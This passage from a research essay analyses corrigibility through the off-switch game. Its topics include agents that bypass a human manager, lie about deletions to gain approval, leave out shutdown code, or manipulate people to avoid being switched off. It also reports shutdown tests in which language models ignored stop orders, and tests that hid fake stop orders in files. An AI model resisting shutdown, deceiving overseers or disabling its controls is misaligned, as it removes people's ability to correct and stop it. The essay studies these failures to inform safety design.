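Both agents are individually corrigible. When the other is off, each expects 0.49 from waiting, 0.48 from acting and 0 from switching itself off.

Suppose both agents intend to wait. Agent 1 expects 0.39 from waiting and 0.41 from launching its campaign, so it launches. Agent 2 then expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Agent 1 now expects −0.10, but going back to waiting would lower this to −0.18. Both acting is the only pure equilibrium, because it is the only cell of the table where neither agent can do better by changing its choice alone.

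The agents act because each distrusts the other's campaign. If agent 2 launches and agent 1 waits, the manager must choose between running campaign 2 alone, which agent 1 values at −0.48, and running both, which it values at −0.10. Agent 1 expects the manager to run campaign 2 alone about 41% of the time, and it can prevent this by launching its own campaign. Agent 2 has the same reason to launch when agent 1 does.

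By their own estimates, both agents end up worse off than if both had waited. The outcome resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma, except that acting isn't always the better choice, since each agent would wait if the other were switched off.

### When utilities add

The problem disappears if each campaign has its own budget, so that running both earns u₁ + u₂. Agrawal and colleagues prove that when utilities add in this way, a group is corrigible if and only if every agent in it is individually corrigible.

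To see why, suppose that both agents wait. The manager chooses among running both campaigns, campaign 1, campaign 2 or neither, and the noisy policy gives these options the weights

exp(u₁/β) × exp(u₂/β), exp(u₁/β), exp(u₂/β) and 1

We would get the same weights by multiplying those of two separate decisions, one about each campaign. The manager therefore approves campaign 1 with probability π(u₁) and campaign 2 with probability π(u₂), just as if each agent had asked alone. When only one agent waits, the other's campaign adds the same amount to both of the manager's options, so it doesn't affect the manager's decision.

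Agent 1's expected payoff is then always a sum of two parts:

v(agent 1's choice) + v(agent 2's choice)

Here v is the value the choice would have in the single-agent game, under agent 1's beliefs. Agent 1 can't affect the second part, so it ranks its own options as it would alone. If waiting is best for agent 1 when agent 2 is off, it is also best when agent 2 acts or waits.

So if both agents are individually corrigible, both waiting is an equilibrium, and in any equilibrium neither strictly prefers another option to waiting. If they are strictly corrigible, both waiting is the only pure equilibrium. If either agent isn't individually corrigible, it would do better to stop waiting, so both waiting can't be an equilibrium. The proof works for any beliefs and any number of agents.

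The result depends on how the manager makes mistakes. It holds for any approval policy if the manager answers each request separately. But if the manager compares all four combinations at once and misjudges each by a random, normally distributed amount, the decision no longer splits exactly into two separate ones.

### Marginal contributions

When utilities don't simply add, Agrawal and colleagues look at an agent's *marginal contribution*, which is the difference its action makes given what the other agent does. Suppose agent 2 acts, and let f be the utility if both act. Agent 1's marginal contribution is

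z = f − u₂

If agent 1 switches itself off, the result is u₂. If it acts, the result is u₂ + z. If it waits, the human approves with probability π(z), which depends only on the difference z between the two outcomes. Subtracting u₂ from each result leaves 0 for switching off, z for acting and an average of π(z)z for waiting. These are the payoffs of the original off-switch game, with z in place of U. Agent 1 is therefore corrigible while agent 2 acts if and only if its belief about z meets the single-agent definition. Agrawal and colleagues call this the marginal contribution principle.

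In the simplest example, running both actions adds a fixed bonus of 0.15, so f = u₁ + u₂ + 0.15 and z = u₁ + 0.15. With σ = β = 1, an agent waits if the mean of its belief is between −0.5 and 0.5. An agent whose belief about its own action has mean 0.4 therefore waits when it is alone. If a second agent acts, the mean of z is 0.55, which is above 0.5, so the first agent acts without waiting.

The presence of another agent can also make an agent more willing to wait. An agent whose belief has mean −0.6 would switch itself off if alone. With the same bonus and the other agent acting, the mean of z is −0.45, so the agent waits.

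For agent 1 in the advertising example, z = 0.4(u₁ − u₂) has mean 0.384 and variance 0.32, so the boundary σ²/(2β) is 0.16. For agent 2, the mean is 0.576 and the boundary is 0.36. Both agents were just inside the boundary when alone, but they are well outside it here. The same failure can occur when the agents start further inside the boundary. If the means of u₁ and u₂ were 0.35 and −0.35, each agent would gain about 0.05 by waiting when alone, yet both acting would still be an equilibrium.

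Distrust of the other campaign explains only part of this. Splitting the budget also lowers the stakes, which leads the noisy policy to make more mistakes. If there were no second agent and the firm ran campaign 1 on 40% of the budget, for a profit of 0.4u₁, the mean would be 0.192 and the boundary 0.08. Agent 1 would then launch without asking, even though it had nobody to pre-empt.

In Agrawal and colleagues' model, a group can be incorrigible only if the human manager can make mistakes. A manager who never errs picks the best available option, and an agent that waits can only add to those options. Waiting is therefore at least as good as acting or switching off, whatever the other agent does. Agrawal and colleagues state this for agents that know every utility, but it also holds for uncertain agents because the argument applies to each possible set of utilities separately.

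### How common is failure?

Agrawal and colleagues describe the additive case as "knife-edge", because even a slight departure from it can break the result. In a footnote, they say they checked several other ways of combining utilities, including weighted sums, maximums and minimums, and that failure is "the norm". The paper's plots of failure cover only the 40/60 split. The researchers promised the other plots for an extended version, which does not seem to have appeared as of December 2026.

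We can check one of these cases directly with the marginal contribution principle. Suppose only the better of two actions counts, so f is the larger of u₁ and u₂. Then z is never negative, so vetoing one agent while the other is acting is always a mistake. If each agent thinks its own action might be the better one, both acting is an equilibrium whatever else they believe. If the human makes mistakes, no such group is corrigible.

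The bonus of 0.15 has a much smaller effect. If σ = β = 1 and both agents are individually corrigible, each agent's mean can lie from −0.5 to 0.5. Both acting is an equilibrium only if both means are at least 0.35, which holds for about 2% of the possible pairs. So Agrawal and colleagues may well be right that most ways of combining utilities allow failure, but this doesn't mean most groups will fail.

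Another claim in a footnote looks wrong. Agrawal and colleagues say that individually corrigible agents stay corrigible when their actions are worth something only in combination, and they leave the proof to the extended version. Suppose two agents each hold one of the two keys to a vault, and turning only one key does nothing. Each agent is individually corrigible, because all of its options tie at 0 when the other is off. Suppose also that both believe opening the vault is worth 2 on average, with σ = β = 1. If one agent turns its key, the other's marginal contribution has mean 2, far above the boundary of 0.5, so the other turns its key without asking. Both agents acting without asking is therefore an equilibrium, which makes the group incorrigible.

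In a CV summary of the project, Agrawal attributes collective resistance to shutdown mainly to differences between the agents' beliefs and the way their actions combine. The second cause seems more basic, because individually corrigible agents stay corrigible however much they disagree when their utilities add, but with the bonus of 0.15 they can stop being corrigible even if they agree completely. For example, if both believe that each action has mean utility 0.4, and one acts, the other expects 0.95 from acting and 0.93 from waiting, so it prefers to act.

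### A more hopeful result

Dable-Heath and colleagues had already studied two agents under one human, and they concluded that designers can give such agents beliefs that keep them corrigible. When an agent in their model asks the human to choose between its two ordinary actions, the human picks the best option with probability p and the worst otherwise, and p does not depend on how much is at stake. They call a game corrigible if its only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to ask. Agrawal and colleagues allow other equilibria, provided that in each one waiting is at least as good for every agent as its alternatives.

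Dable-Heath and colleagues make the agents unsure which of two games they are playing. In one case, each game gives each agent a best action whatever the other does, as with two industrial robots unsure which of two resources to process. The robots then become more willing to ask the human as the human becomes more reliable.

In another case, one of the possible games resembles rock-paper-scissors, so each agent's best action depends on the other's. For some beliefs, an agent then becomes *less* willing to ask as the human becomes more reliable. Dable-Heath and colleagues call this counterintuitive and do not fully explain it. One reason for caution is that they set the payoffs so that each agent gets its best outcome when both ask a rational human. No human could do this in the rock-paper-scissors game, because each agent's best outcome is the other's worst.

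They also consider an agent that defends a computer network against an attacker. Only the defender can ask for help, and the human has seen the attacker's move. Suppose the attacker is equally likely to target either of two servers, and the defender gets 10 for protecting the right one and 0 otherwise. Guessing earns 5 on average, while asking a human who is right 90% of the time earns 9. They prove that an uncertain defender prefers to ask a human who is always right, gains nothing from one who answers at random and never prefers to ask one who is always wrong. These results match the single-agent game, as we would expect when only one agent can ask. Dable-Heath and colleagues expect defenders to ask less often when they face more attackers and have more possible actions, because the human's answers will be less informative.

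### Taking turns, talking and several overseers

Agrawal and colleagues derive most of their results for two agents that choose at the same time, can't communicate and answer to one human. They suggest that each of these restrictions could matter, and the advertising example shows how much the order of moves can matter.

Suppose agent 1 chooses first and agent 2 sees its choice. If agent 1 launches, agent 2 will launch too, and agent 1 expects −0.10. If agent 1 waits, agent 2 does slightly better by waiting too (0.40 against 0.39), and agent 1 expects 0.39. Agent 1 therefore waits, and so does agent 2.

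Now suppose agent 2 chooses first. If it waits, agent 1 will launch, and agent 2 expects a payoff of 0.03. If agent 2 launches, agent 1 will launch too, and agent 2 expects 0.10. If it switches itself off, agent 1 will wait, and agent 2 expects 0.01. Agent 2 therefore launches, and both campaigns run without approval. A designer could make this group wait by having agent 1 commit first, but would have to know the payoffs to choose the right order.

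Communication might also help the agents coordinate on waiting, though Agrawal and colleagues warn that agents might misrepresent their intentions. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that, for a single agent, a limited ability to communicate can even reduce deference.

The agents' beliefs are also fixed. Each knows that the other has the opposite opinion of both campaigns, but neither treats this as evidence. If they compromised on a mean of 0 for both campaigns, with the same standard deviation as before, waiting would be best for each of them whatever the other did.

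Agrawal and colleagues expect that several overseers would make matters worse. Their main model has one human, and all the agents receive that human's utility. In the undersea cable example, the two countries each have their own interests, so their systems could conflict even if each served its own government perfectly.

### A property of an agent or of a situation?

In the advertising example, both agents pass the individual test and then bypass the manager. This is consistent with the definition, because when we apply it to the choice each agent faces once the other has launched, we correctly predict that neither will wait. The individual test gives a different result because it covers only the case where the other agent is off.

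Only what each action would add changes between the two tests. The agents' opinions of the campaigns and of the manager stay the same. Another agent can change what an action does, and this can change all five numbers to which Wängberg and colleagues reduced the decision. So the definition describes an agent in a particular situation, as it did for the agent that asked about the folder but not about the temporary files.

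Similarly, in Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem, a designer must say in which circumstances an agent should shut down, because the desirable behaviour may depend on the circumstances. We could likewise call agent 2 corrigible about launching its campaign while agent 1 waits, but incorrigible once agent 1 has launched.

A stricter test would require that waiting be an agent's best choice whatever the other agents do. When utilities add, an agent passes this test exactly when it is individually corrigible. Both advertising agents would fail, so the firm would have a warning before it used them together. But the test can be too strict to be useful. If only the better of two actions counts and the human sometimes errs, an agent fails whenever it thinks its own action might be the better one.

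*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* instead proposes an agent that ranks keeping the off switch working above its ordinary goals. Such an agent would not bypass the manager just because another agent had done so, and its willingness to wait would depend much less on which other agents are present. But it would also wait for a manager who was likely to give the wrong answer.

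## What the definition leaves out of corrigibility

An agent can wait for approval and still lie about what it wants to do. The off-switch definition may count it as corrigible anyway, because the definition compares only the values of waiting, acting and switching off. Soares and colleagues asked for much more in 2015. In their sense, a corrigible agent must at least:

- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
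- not try to manipulate or deceive them
- tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the fault
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes itself, and build only agents that are corrigible too

### Four requirements and one inequality

The definition comes closest to capturing the first requirement. If Δ is positive, the agent expects to do better by leaving the human able to switch it off. The game has no move for altering the agent, but Wängberg and colleagues point out that people can alter an agent while it is off.

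An agent can accept some corrections and still resist the most important one. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximise everybody's inner satisfaction, and who plan to correct it by saying when they are dissatisfied. The agent would have an incentive to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, so its Δ could be positive for each choice of drug. But it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people by turning it off.

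The definition does not require honesty. Suppose the agent that wants to delete the folder must ask the overcautious human, whose needless refusals make Δ −0.4. If the agent falsely describes the deletion as a move to an archive, the human approves every good request and stops only one bad request in five, when they happen to recognise a folder that somebody uses. Asking is then worth 9 − 0.8 × 5 = 5, compared with 4 for deleting without asking, so Δ is 1 and the lie has made the agent strictly corrigible. The definition allows this because the approval policy π(U) gives only the chance that the human says yes, not what the agent told them.

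The definition comes closer to meeting the third requirement. If the human is always right but a fault blocks one veto in five, and the agent acts whenever a veto is blocked, the value of waiting falls from 9 to 8. The agent would therefore repair the switch if the repair reduced its payoff by less than 1. In general, if acting is the agent's best alternative and vetoes fail with probability f, a repair is worth fΔ. Uncertainty therefore gives the agent some reason to maintain its switch, but the definition doesn't require it to do so. If the switch never works, Δ is 0, as it is with a human who approves everything, and the agent counts as corrigible although nobody can stop it.

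The definition also leaves out anything the agent builds. Suppose the agent asks to install a program that deletes old folders every night, and the human approves. If the program has no off switch, the agent has broken the fourth requirement, but it may still meet the definition because it waited for permission.

### Failures that the rules exclude

Some failures cannot occur in the game. The human's answer takes effect directly, so the agent cannot ask and then ignore a "no".

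*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) drops the rule against ignoring orders. Suppose an agent with a fixed goal scores 10 for finishing an action and 0 if it stops, and the human will want to stop it. The agent could unplug its switch, which would lower its score by 1. Without the rule, it does best by leaving the switch alone and ignoring the order, for a score of 10. If it has to obey orders, it unplugs the switch first and scores 9. The rule changes how this agent resists, but the agent is still not corrigible under the definition, because unplugging the switch counts as acting.

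An uncertain agent that meets the definition has no reason to overrule a "no" if it has only a single decision to make. If acting is its best alternative to waiting, waiting can be at least as good only if a "no" would lower its estimate of U to 0 or below. If switching off is its best alternative, it already expects acting to do harm, and it waits only if the actions the human approves do at least as much good as harm. The actions the human vetoes must then be harmful on average. When there are more rounds to play, the agent can acquire a reason to overrule a "no", as in Freedman and Gleave's 100-round game.

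The game also simplifies shutdown. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it is told to shut down while constructing a building. Stopping all its machinery at once might endanger people nearby, and dismantling the building might take days, during which part of the agent would have to stay on. In the game, "off" is a single outcome worth 0, so the agent never has to choose how to shut down.

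### Neither preventing nor causing the press

The definition compares waiting with acting and with switching off, so it covers one way of preventing a shutdown and one way of causing it. Thornley examines the broader requirement that an agent neither prevent nor cause shutdown, and proves three theorems about how hard it is to meet.

In the first theorem, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. Its choice affects only the chance of a press, not what happens after a press or without one. Thornley proves that an agent that prefers the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause the press. The proof makes six assumptions:

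- The agent's preferences between two options do not depend on what else is available.
- They are transitive, so an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- It looks at least one step ahead.
- It prefers a better chance of an outcome it prefers.
- It doesn't care how probability is divided among outcomes it ranks equally.
- It has no objection to tampering as such.

This theorem may not apply to an agent in the off-switch game, because the human's answer is informative. If the agent leaves the human in control and the human doesn't veto the deletion, the files are probably unwanted. If the agent has blocked the veto, it learns nothing from not receiving one. The agent's choice therefore affects what it can expect when nobody presses the button, which Thornley's set-up does not allow. If the human answers at random, the set-up applies again, and an agent that expects the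 deletion to do good bypasses the human, as the theorem predicts.

Thornley's second theorem shows that a useful agent can rarely be indifferent about the button. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts before shutting down, either early or late, and prefers more facts to fewer when the shutdown time is the same. There are 36 ways to pair an early outcome with a late one. If the agent's preferences are transitive and *complete*, meaning that it ranks any two outcomes or treats them as equally good, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of those pairs. For example, if it is indifferent between 4 facts with an early shutdown and 3 with a late one, it must prefer 5 with an early shutdown to 3 with a late one. In at least 30 pairs, it has a preference about when it shuts down.

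The third theorem concerns agents that plan ahead. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts in the second step of its work than 50 in the first, and does not care whether there is an extra step in which it discovers nothing. Thornley shows that this agent will give up 50 facts in the first step to prevent a shutdown before the second. More patient agents will give up more. The off-switch definition compares options at one moment, so it does not measure what an agent would give up beforehand to influence the human's decision.

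Thornley doubts that training the agent to dislike tampering would give much assurance. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still build a decoy button, make threats or talk people out of pressing the real one. Even a general aversion to tampering might not outweigh an unusually large gain. Soares and colleagues similarly objected that penalizing deception would give the agent a reason to search for ways of misleading people that the penalty did not cover.

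Thornley's target is narrower than the 2015 one, since it doesn't require the agent to let people modify it or to repair its shutdown button. This makes the theorems more discouraging, because they show that even the narrower target is difficult to meet.

### Utility indifference

*Utility indifference* is an attempt to remove the agent's preference about the button by compensating it for a press. Stuart Armstrong proposed the idea, and Soares and colleagues analysed a version of it. Let N be the agent's utility function for ordinary work and S one that rewards shutting down. The agent gets N if nobody presses the button and S + f if somebody does, where

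f = E[N | not pressed] − E[S | pressed]

The agent recalculates f for each action it considers. The second term cancels the utility it expects from shutting down, and the first adds the utility it would have expected from ordinary work. Its expected utility is E[N | not pressed] with or without a press, so it gains nothing by merely changing the chance of a press.

The known fault is that f also compensates the agent for damaging its own shutdown mechanism. Suppose the agent that writes software for construction machines can save a little effort by leaving out the code that stops them.

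| The software | N if not pressed | S if pressed | f | S + f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines obey a shutdown order | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Machines ignore it | 10.01 | −1,000 | 1,010.01 | 10.01 |

The agent leaves out the code because doing so gains it 0.01, even though a shutdown would then be a disaster. Arbital's *Utility indifference* attributes the fault to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility, which makes the compensation larger the worse a shutdown would go.

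Another version treats the chance of a press as fixed, at 25% for instance, whatever the agent does. In Arbital's example, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. Such an agent might seize the button and commit to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hit. It would then behave as if the chance of a collision had fallen to 25%.

Jessica Taylor's *causal indifference* fixes the fault in the table. The agent plans for both cases as if something beyond its influence had set the button, and adds the two values without compensation. Software that obeys scores 10 + 0 = 10, and software that doesn't scores 10.01 − 1,000 = −989.99, so the agent includes the code. But Carey and Everitt note in *Human Control* (2023) that the agent still has no incentive to keep the human properly informed.

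*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) belongs to the same tradition but has a wider aim. It describes a safety layer meant to stop an agent from resisting when authorised people change its goals.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define control by the agent's actions and their consequences rather than by its preferences. In their model, the agent first makes a decision in which it might mislead the human or build other agents. The human then gives an instruction, and the agent chooses whether to comply. A separate variable, S, records whether the agent and everything it has built have actually shut down.

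Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new window after the user has asked. Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience.** If the human requests shutdown, the agent certainly shuts down: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. Here H = 0 is a request to shut down, S = 0 means that shutdown has happened, and "do" means that the condition also covers requests the human would not normally make.
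- **Vigilance.** The agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what the human knows, continuing has a lower expected utility than shutting down.
- **Caution.** Shutting the agent down has an expected utility of at least 0, a neutral level. Without this condition, the agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Together, these conditions guarantee that the agent's expected utility to the human is at least 0. Whenever continuing looks worse than shutting down, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient agent complies, so the agent continues only when continuing looks at least as good. The human therefore does at least as well on average as by always shutting the agent down, which caution guarantees has an expected utility of at least 0.

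This definition and the off-switch one can disagree completely. Suppose an agent always asks before deleting the folder, and its switch works.

| The human | Δ | Corrigible in the off-switch sense | Shutdown instructable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses 60% of good requests and every bad one | −0.4 | No | Yes |
| Approves every good request and 99% of bad ones | 0.05 | Yes | No |

A human can refuse needlessly any number of times and still be vigilant, so the first human qualifies. The second doesn't, because they let harmful deletions through. Someone who mainly wants to prevent disasters should prefer Carey and Everitt's classification here.

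Carey and Everitt's definition also covers most of the 2015 list. An obedient agent needs a working shutdown mechanism, and anything it has built must shut down too. Vigilance and caution prevent it from avoiding shutdown by threats, deception or withholding information. But the agent could still manipulate people in other ways. For example, it might cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would not have to stop it if the overall result is good.

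Carey and Everitt also consider a *shutdown-aligned* agent, which shuts down whenever continuing would be worse for the human, given what the human knows, even if nobody asks it to. If it is also cautious, its expected utility to the human is again at least 0. But a shutdown-aligned chatbot could manipulate its user into giving the wrong instruction and then do the opposite, which is what the user really wants. If the user cared only about being obeyed, this would give them a utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutting down.

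*Non-obstruction*, a test that Alexander Turner proposed in 2020, detects this problem. An agent passes the test for a given change in the human's values, and in the behaviour that goes with them, if the human would still do at least as well with the agent as by shutting it down. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent passes for every change that leaves the human vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. People who aren't sure that an agent understands their values therefore have a reason to want obedience as well as good results.

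The weakness of this approach is that vigilance and caution depend on the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who knew this function could build an agent to maximise it instead. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human, but doubt that existing methods can guarantee vigilance. The off-switch definition avoids this difficulty because it uses only the agent's beliefs about the function.

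### Five ranked objectives

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* builds the requirements into the agent's goals. The agent scores each outcome in five ways, in descending order of importance:

1. **Deference:** +1 for waiting, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything the agent says is true, and −1 otherwise.
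4. **Caution:** a penalty for changing how well people could achieve a range of other goals, which discourages irreversible actions.
5. **Usefulness:** the ordinary value of the task, within fixed limits.

The agent adds these scores using weights far enough apart that usefulness can't outweigh the others. Suppose deference has a weight of 1 and usefulness a weight of 0.001. The agent then asks the careless human who approves 90% of requests, because asking gains 2 for deference and loses 0.4 in usefulness, which counts for only 0.0004 after weighting.

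Nayebi proves that in a one-round game where the agent can also send messages, the agent's best policy is always to wait, preserve the switch and tell the truth. The theorem covers all the 2015 criteria for the shutdown problem except the one about new agents, which the one-round game leaves out. It holds whatever the agent and the human know, and even if the human makes mistakes. The agent doesn't have to be uncertain about what the human wants. Because it values waiting in itself, it would wait for approval even if it were certain its action was good.

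The same feature can harm the human. Suppose the agent is certain that deleting the folder would be worth −50, and the only human it can ask is the careless one. Switching itself off would lower its deference score, so it asks, and the human loses 45 on average. Nayebi accepts that an agent can be corrigible without being beneficial. He proves that this agent benefits the human on average if the human is vigilant and shutdown is safe, as in Carey and Everitt's conditions. The agent also asks about every trivial action.

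Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds and to copies that inherit the same objectives, but the conditions are very restrictive. Let γ be the weight the agent gives to a payoff one round later. The theorem requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest score possible in one round. One of these margins is smaller than the weight on caution. The largest score is more than four times that weight, because the three objectives above caution all have larger weights. Therefore 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, so γ must be below 1/9. An agent that cares so little about the next round can hardly plan, and Thornley's third theorem suggests it would not be very useful.

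In 2025 Nayebi called the design the first implementable framework for corrigibility. In the 2026 version, Nayebi calls it a complete formal solution for the off-switch game, but not a ready-made one for current language models.

Hudson's approach also doesn't rely on uncertainty. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same if nobody could change the goal, and gives a method for converting other goals into corrigible ones. The agent gets the value each action would have if it could reject orders without losing any value, plus a small bonus for accepting them. In the unplugging example, with a bonus of 0.1, leaving the switch alone and accepting orders scores 10.1, and unplugging the switch scores at most 9.1. If unplugging lost the agent no value, however, it would be indifferent between the two.

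### Extending or replacing the definition

The off-switch definition is much easier to apply than these alternatives. With a normal belief and the noisy approval policy, Agrawal and colleagues need only μ, σ and β to decide whether an agent is corrigible. They don't have to define manipulation, decide what a safe shutdown involves or know what the human really wants.

The definition is narrow because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to study a single incentive, the one an agent has to let people switch it off. With everything else held fixed, we can trace a negative Δ to its source. With the careless human, for example, Δ is negative because the human's vetoes block more benefit than harm. A designer who knows this can look for a better-informed overseer. An agent could violate the 2015 requirements for many reasons, and the list of requirements doesn't help to separate them.

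Some critics want to extend this approach. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* adds private information, and Agrawal and colleagues add other agents. Freedman and Gleave add more rounds and would treat corrigibility as a matter of degree.

Other researchers favour different approaches, which first appeared before Agrawal and colleagues published their definition in 2026. Carey proposed a verified shutdown module that would work even if the rest of the system was faulty, and later, with Everitt, a definition based on behaviour. Nayebi's approach rewards the agent directly for deference. Hudson objects that the off-switch result assumes an agent that already tries to maximise the human's utility, which nobody knows how to build. Thornley is exploring agents with incomplete preferences, which need not rank a longer operating time against a shorter one.

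An extended definition could cover more of the 2015 list. If the agent could choose how to describe its action, we could calculate whether it would gain by lying, as in the archive example. We could do the same for repairing the switch or adding one to a new program. But an agent with the wrong goal or false beliefs about the human would make the same errors when evaluating these options. More comparisons can't correct those errors, which is the strongest reason for wanting a safeguard that does not depend on the agent's own estimates.

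## What the behaviour of language-model agents shows

Most systems that people now call agents are language models connected to tools. The model writes a command, known as a *tool call*, and the surrounding program runs it and returns the result. Such an agent can delete files or send messages, so it often faces a choice like the one in the off-switch game.

In the terms of the off-switch game, a language-model agent acts when it runs a tool call without approval, waits when it asks for permission, and switches itself off when it ends the task unprompted. These matches are loose, since a programming agent that works while its user watches has not asked for permission, but the user can still stop it, perhaps too late. A refusal also rarely ends the agent's work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route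 after a refusal.

An agent can ask a human a question without letting the human decide what it does. When it asks "Which of the two reports do you mean?", it is requesting a fact and still decides what to do with the answer, whereas "May I permanently delete this file?" is a request for permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) counts the two kinds of question separately.

An agent's requests for approval often come from a rule in the product rather than from the model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asks by default for approval before it runs commands or changes files. Because a product rule triggers this prompt, it appears whether or not the model is uncertain, like the hard-coded confirmation prompt discussed earlier.

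The definition also requires a belief about U and a utility for each option, and a language model comes with neither. It may give a probability when asked, but its tool calls may not depend on that number. Researchers therefore have to infer Δ from behaviour, if they can infer it at all.

### Shutdown tests

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish first reported the best-known test in 2025. As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

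Explicitly telling the models to comply with shutdown cut the rate at which they resisted it to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that Grok 4 should comply even if this interrupted its task left its rate at 67%. Telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction cut the rate to 2%.

A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three models by also explaining how to comply. The models complied even when told that a more capable system would replace them. Thorstad concludes that the original study is weak evidence of a general tendency to resist, since it used one harmless task and the problem lay largely with Grok 4. But the problem lay largely with Grok 4 only when the instruction was included. Without it, all three models resisted in most runs.

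*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Elliott Thornley, whose theorems appeared in the previous section, tested newer models on more varied work. The researchers inserted an order to stop into recorded work sessions and noted what each model did next. The sessions came from two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from real developers' work collected in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). Seven models, 150 sessions, six wordings of the order and ten points of interruption gave 63,000 tests.

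In the main tests, a model could check a digital signature to see whether a stop order came from its operator. In a smaller set of runs, it could not check this. The researchers also hid fake stop orders in files and query results, and the right response to these was to carry on.

| Model | Didn't stop: SWE-bench | Didn't stop: Terminal-Bench | Didn't stop: real sessions | Didn't stop: Terminal-Bench, no signature check | Fake orders obeyed, out of 32 |
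|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 |

The rates in the main tests are far below those of 2025, but this doesn't establish that models have improved. The models in the main tests received a direct order to stop, while the 2025 models received a warning about what their next step would trigger.

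The last two columns fit the theory of the off-switch game fairly well. A stop order is evidence against continuing only if it comes from somebody who knows whether continuing would do harm, so an agent has less reason to obey an order it can't trace. Six of the seven models stopped less often on Terminal-Bench without the signature check. But a trained habit of distrusting unverified instructions would produce the same pattern.

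Distrust doesn't explain every failure. In the real sessions, 61% of the failures to stop came after the check had confirmed the order. Biyani and colleagues used another model to classify the reasons models gave, and they caution that these labels don't establish motives. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the order looked suspicious (39%), followed by the importance of the task (22%). In 18.5% of the failures in the real sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing, which looks more like an error in using the controls than resistance.

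The tests also cover only what happens after a shutdown order arrives. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never ordering a shutdown would pass them all.

### What a refusal to stop implies

These tests measure whether an agent ignores a "no", which the rules of the off-switch game don't allow. The results can still be evidence about Δ. As explained earlier, an agent that maximises expected utility and expects an action to do good will wait only if a "no" would lower its estimate of U to 0 or below. If such an agent thinks a "no" is possible but would carry on after one, its Δ was negative before the human answered, meaning it had an incentive not to ask. Stopping is much weaker evidence, because an agent with a negative Δ may stop simply to follow a rule.

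It is doubtful that language models are agents of this kind. The models in these tests had two instructions, to finish a task and to stop, and a refusal to stop may reflect only how the model ranked the two. The results for Grok 4 support this reading, because the sentence that cut its rate from 67% to 2% only specified which instruction came first. It added no information about the value of the maths problems or the reliability of the human.

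Hudson got a similar result by changing the goal. In a task where models had to write code that passed a set of tests, telling them to pursue the corrigible version of that goal greatly reduced their attempts to avoid shutdown. This shows that a model's stated goal affects whether it tries to avoid shutdown, but the experiment didn't test whether uncertainty about the goal has an effect.

Benavoli and colleagues cite shutdown tests as evidence that several language models violate the requirements for a safe assistant. They may be right, but the tests can't show the cause. A model might have the wrong goal, too little uncertainty or too little trust in the human's judgement, and each problem needs a different remedy.

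Ranking instructions badly can also be harmful, even without any wish to survive, as when the coffee robot disabled its switch. If a model resists shutdown whenever nobody has told it which instruction comes first, its safety depends on people remembering to tell it.

### How often agents ask

Data from ordinary use are closer to the choice in the game because they show whether an agent consults anyone before acting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 Claude Code sessions and found that the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also approved every action automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users.

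Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code more often than it asked for clarification, the opposite of Anthropic's result. Claude Code asked in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% and objected to the finished work in about 46%. The researchers were surprised that their figure for asking was so far below Anthropic's. The developers they studied had chosen to publish their sessions and may not be typical, and the two studies may have counted questions differently. Until the difference is explained, it would be unwise to rely on either figure for how often agents ask.

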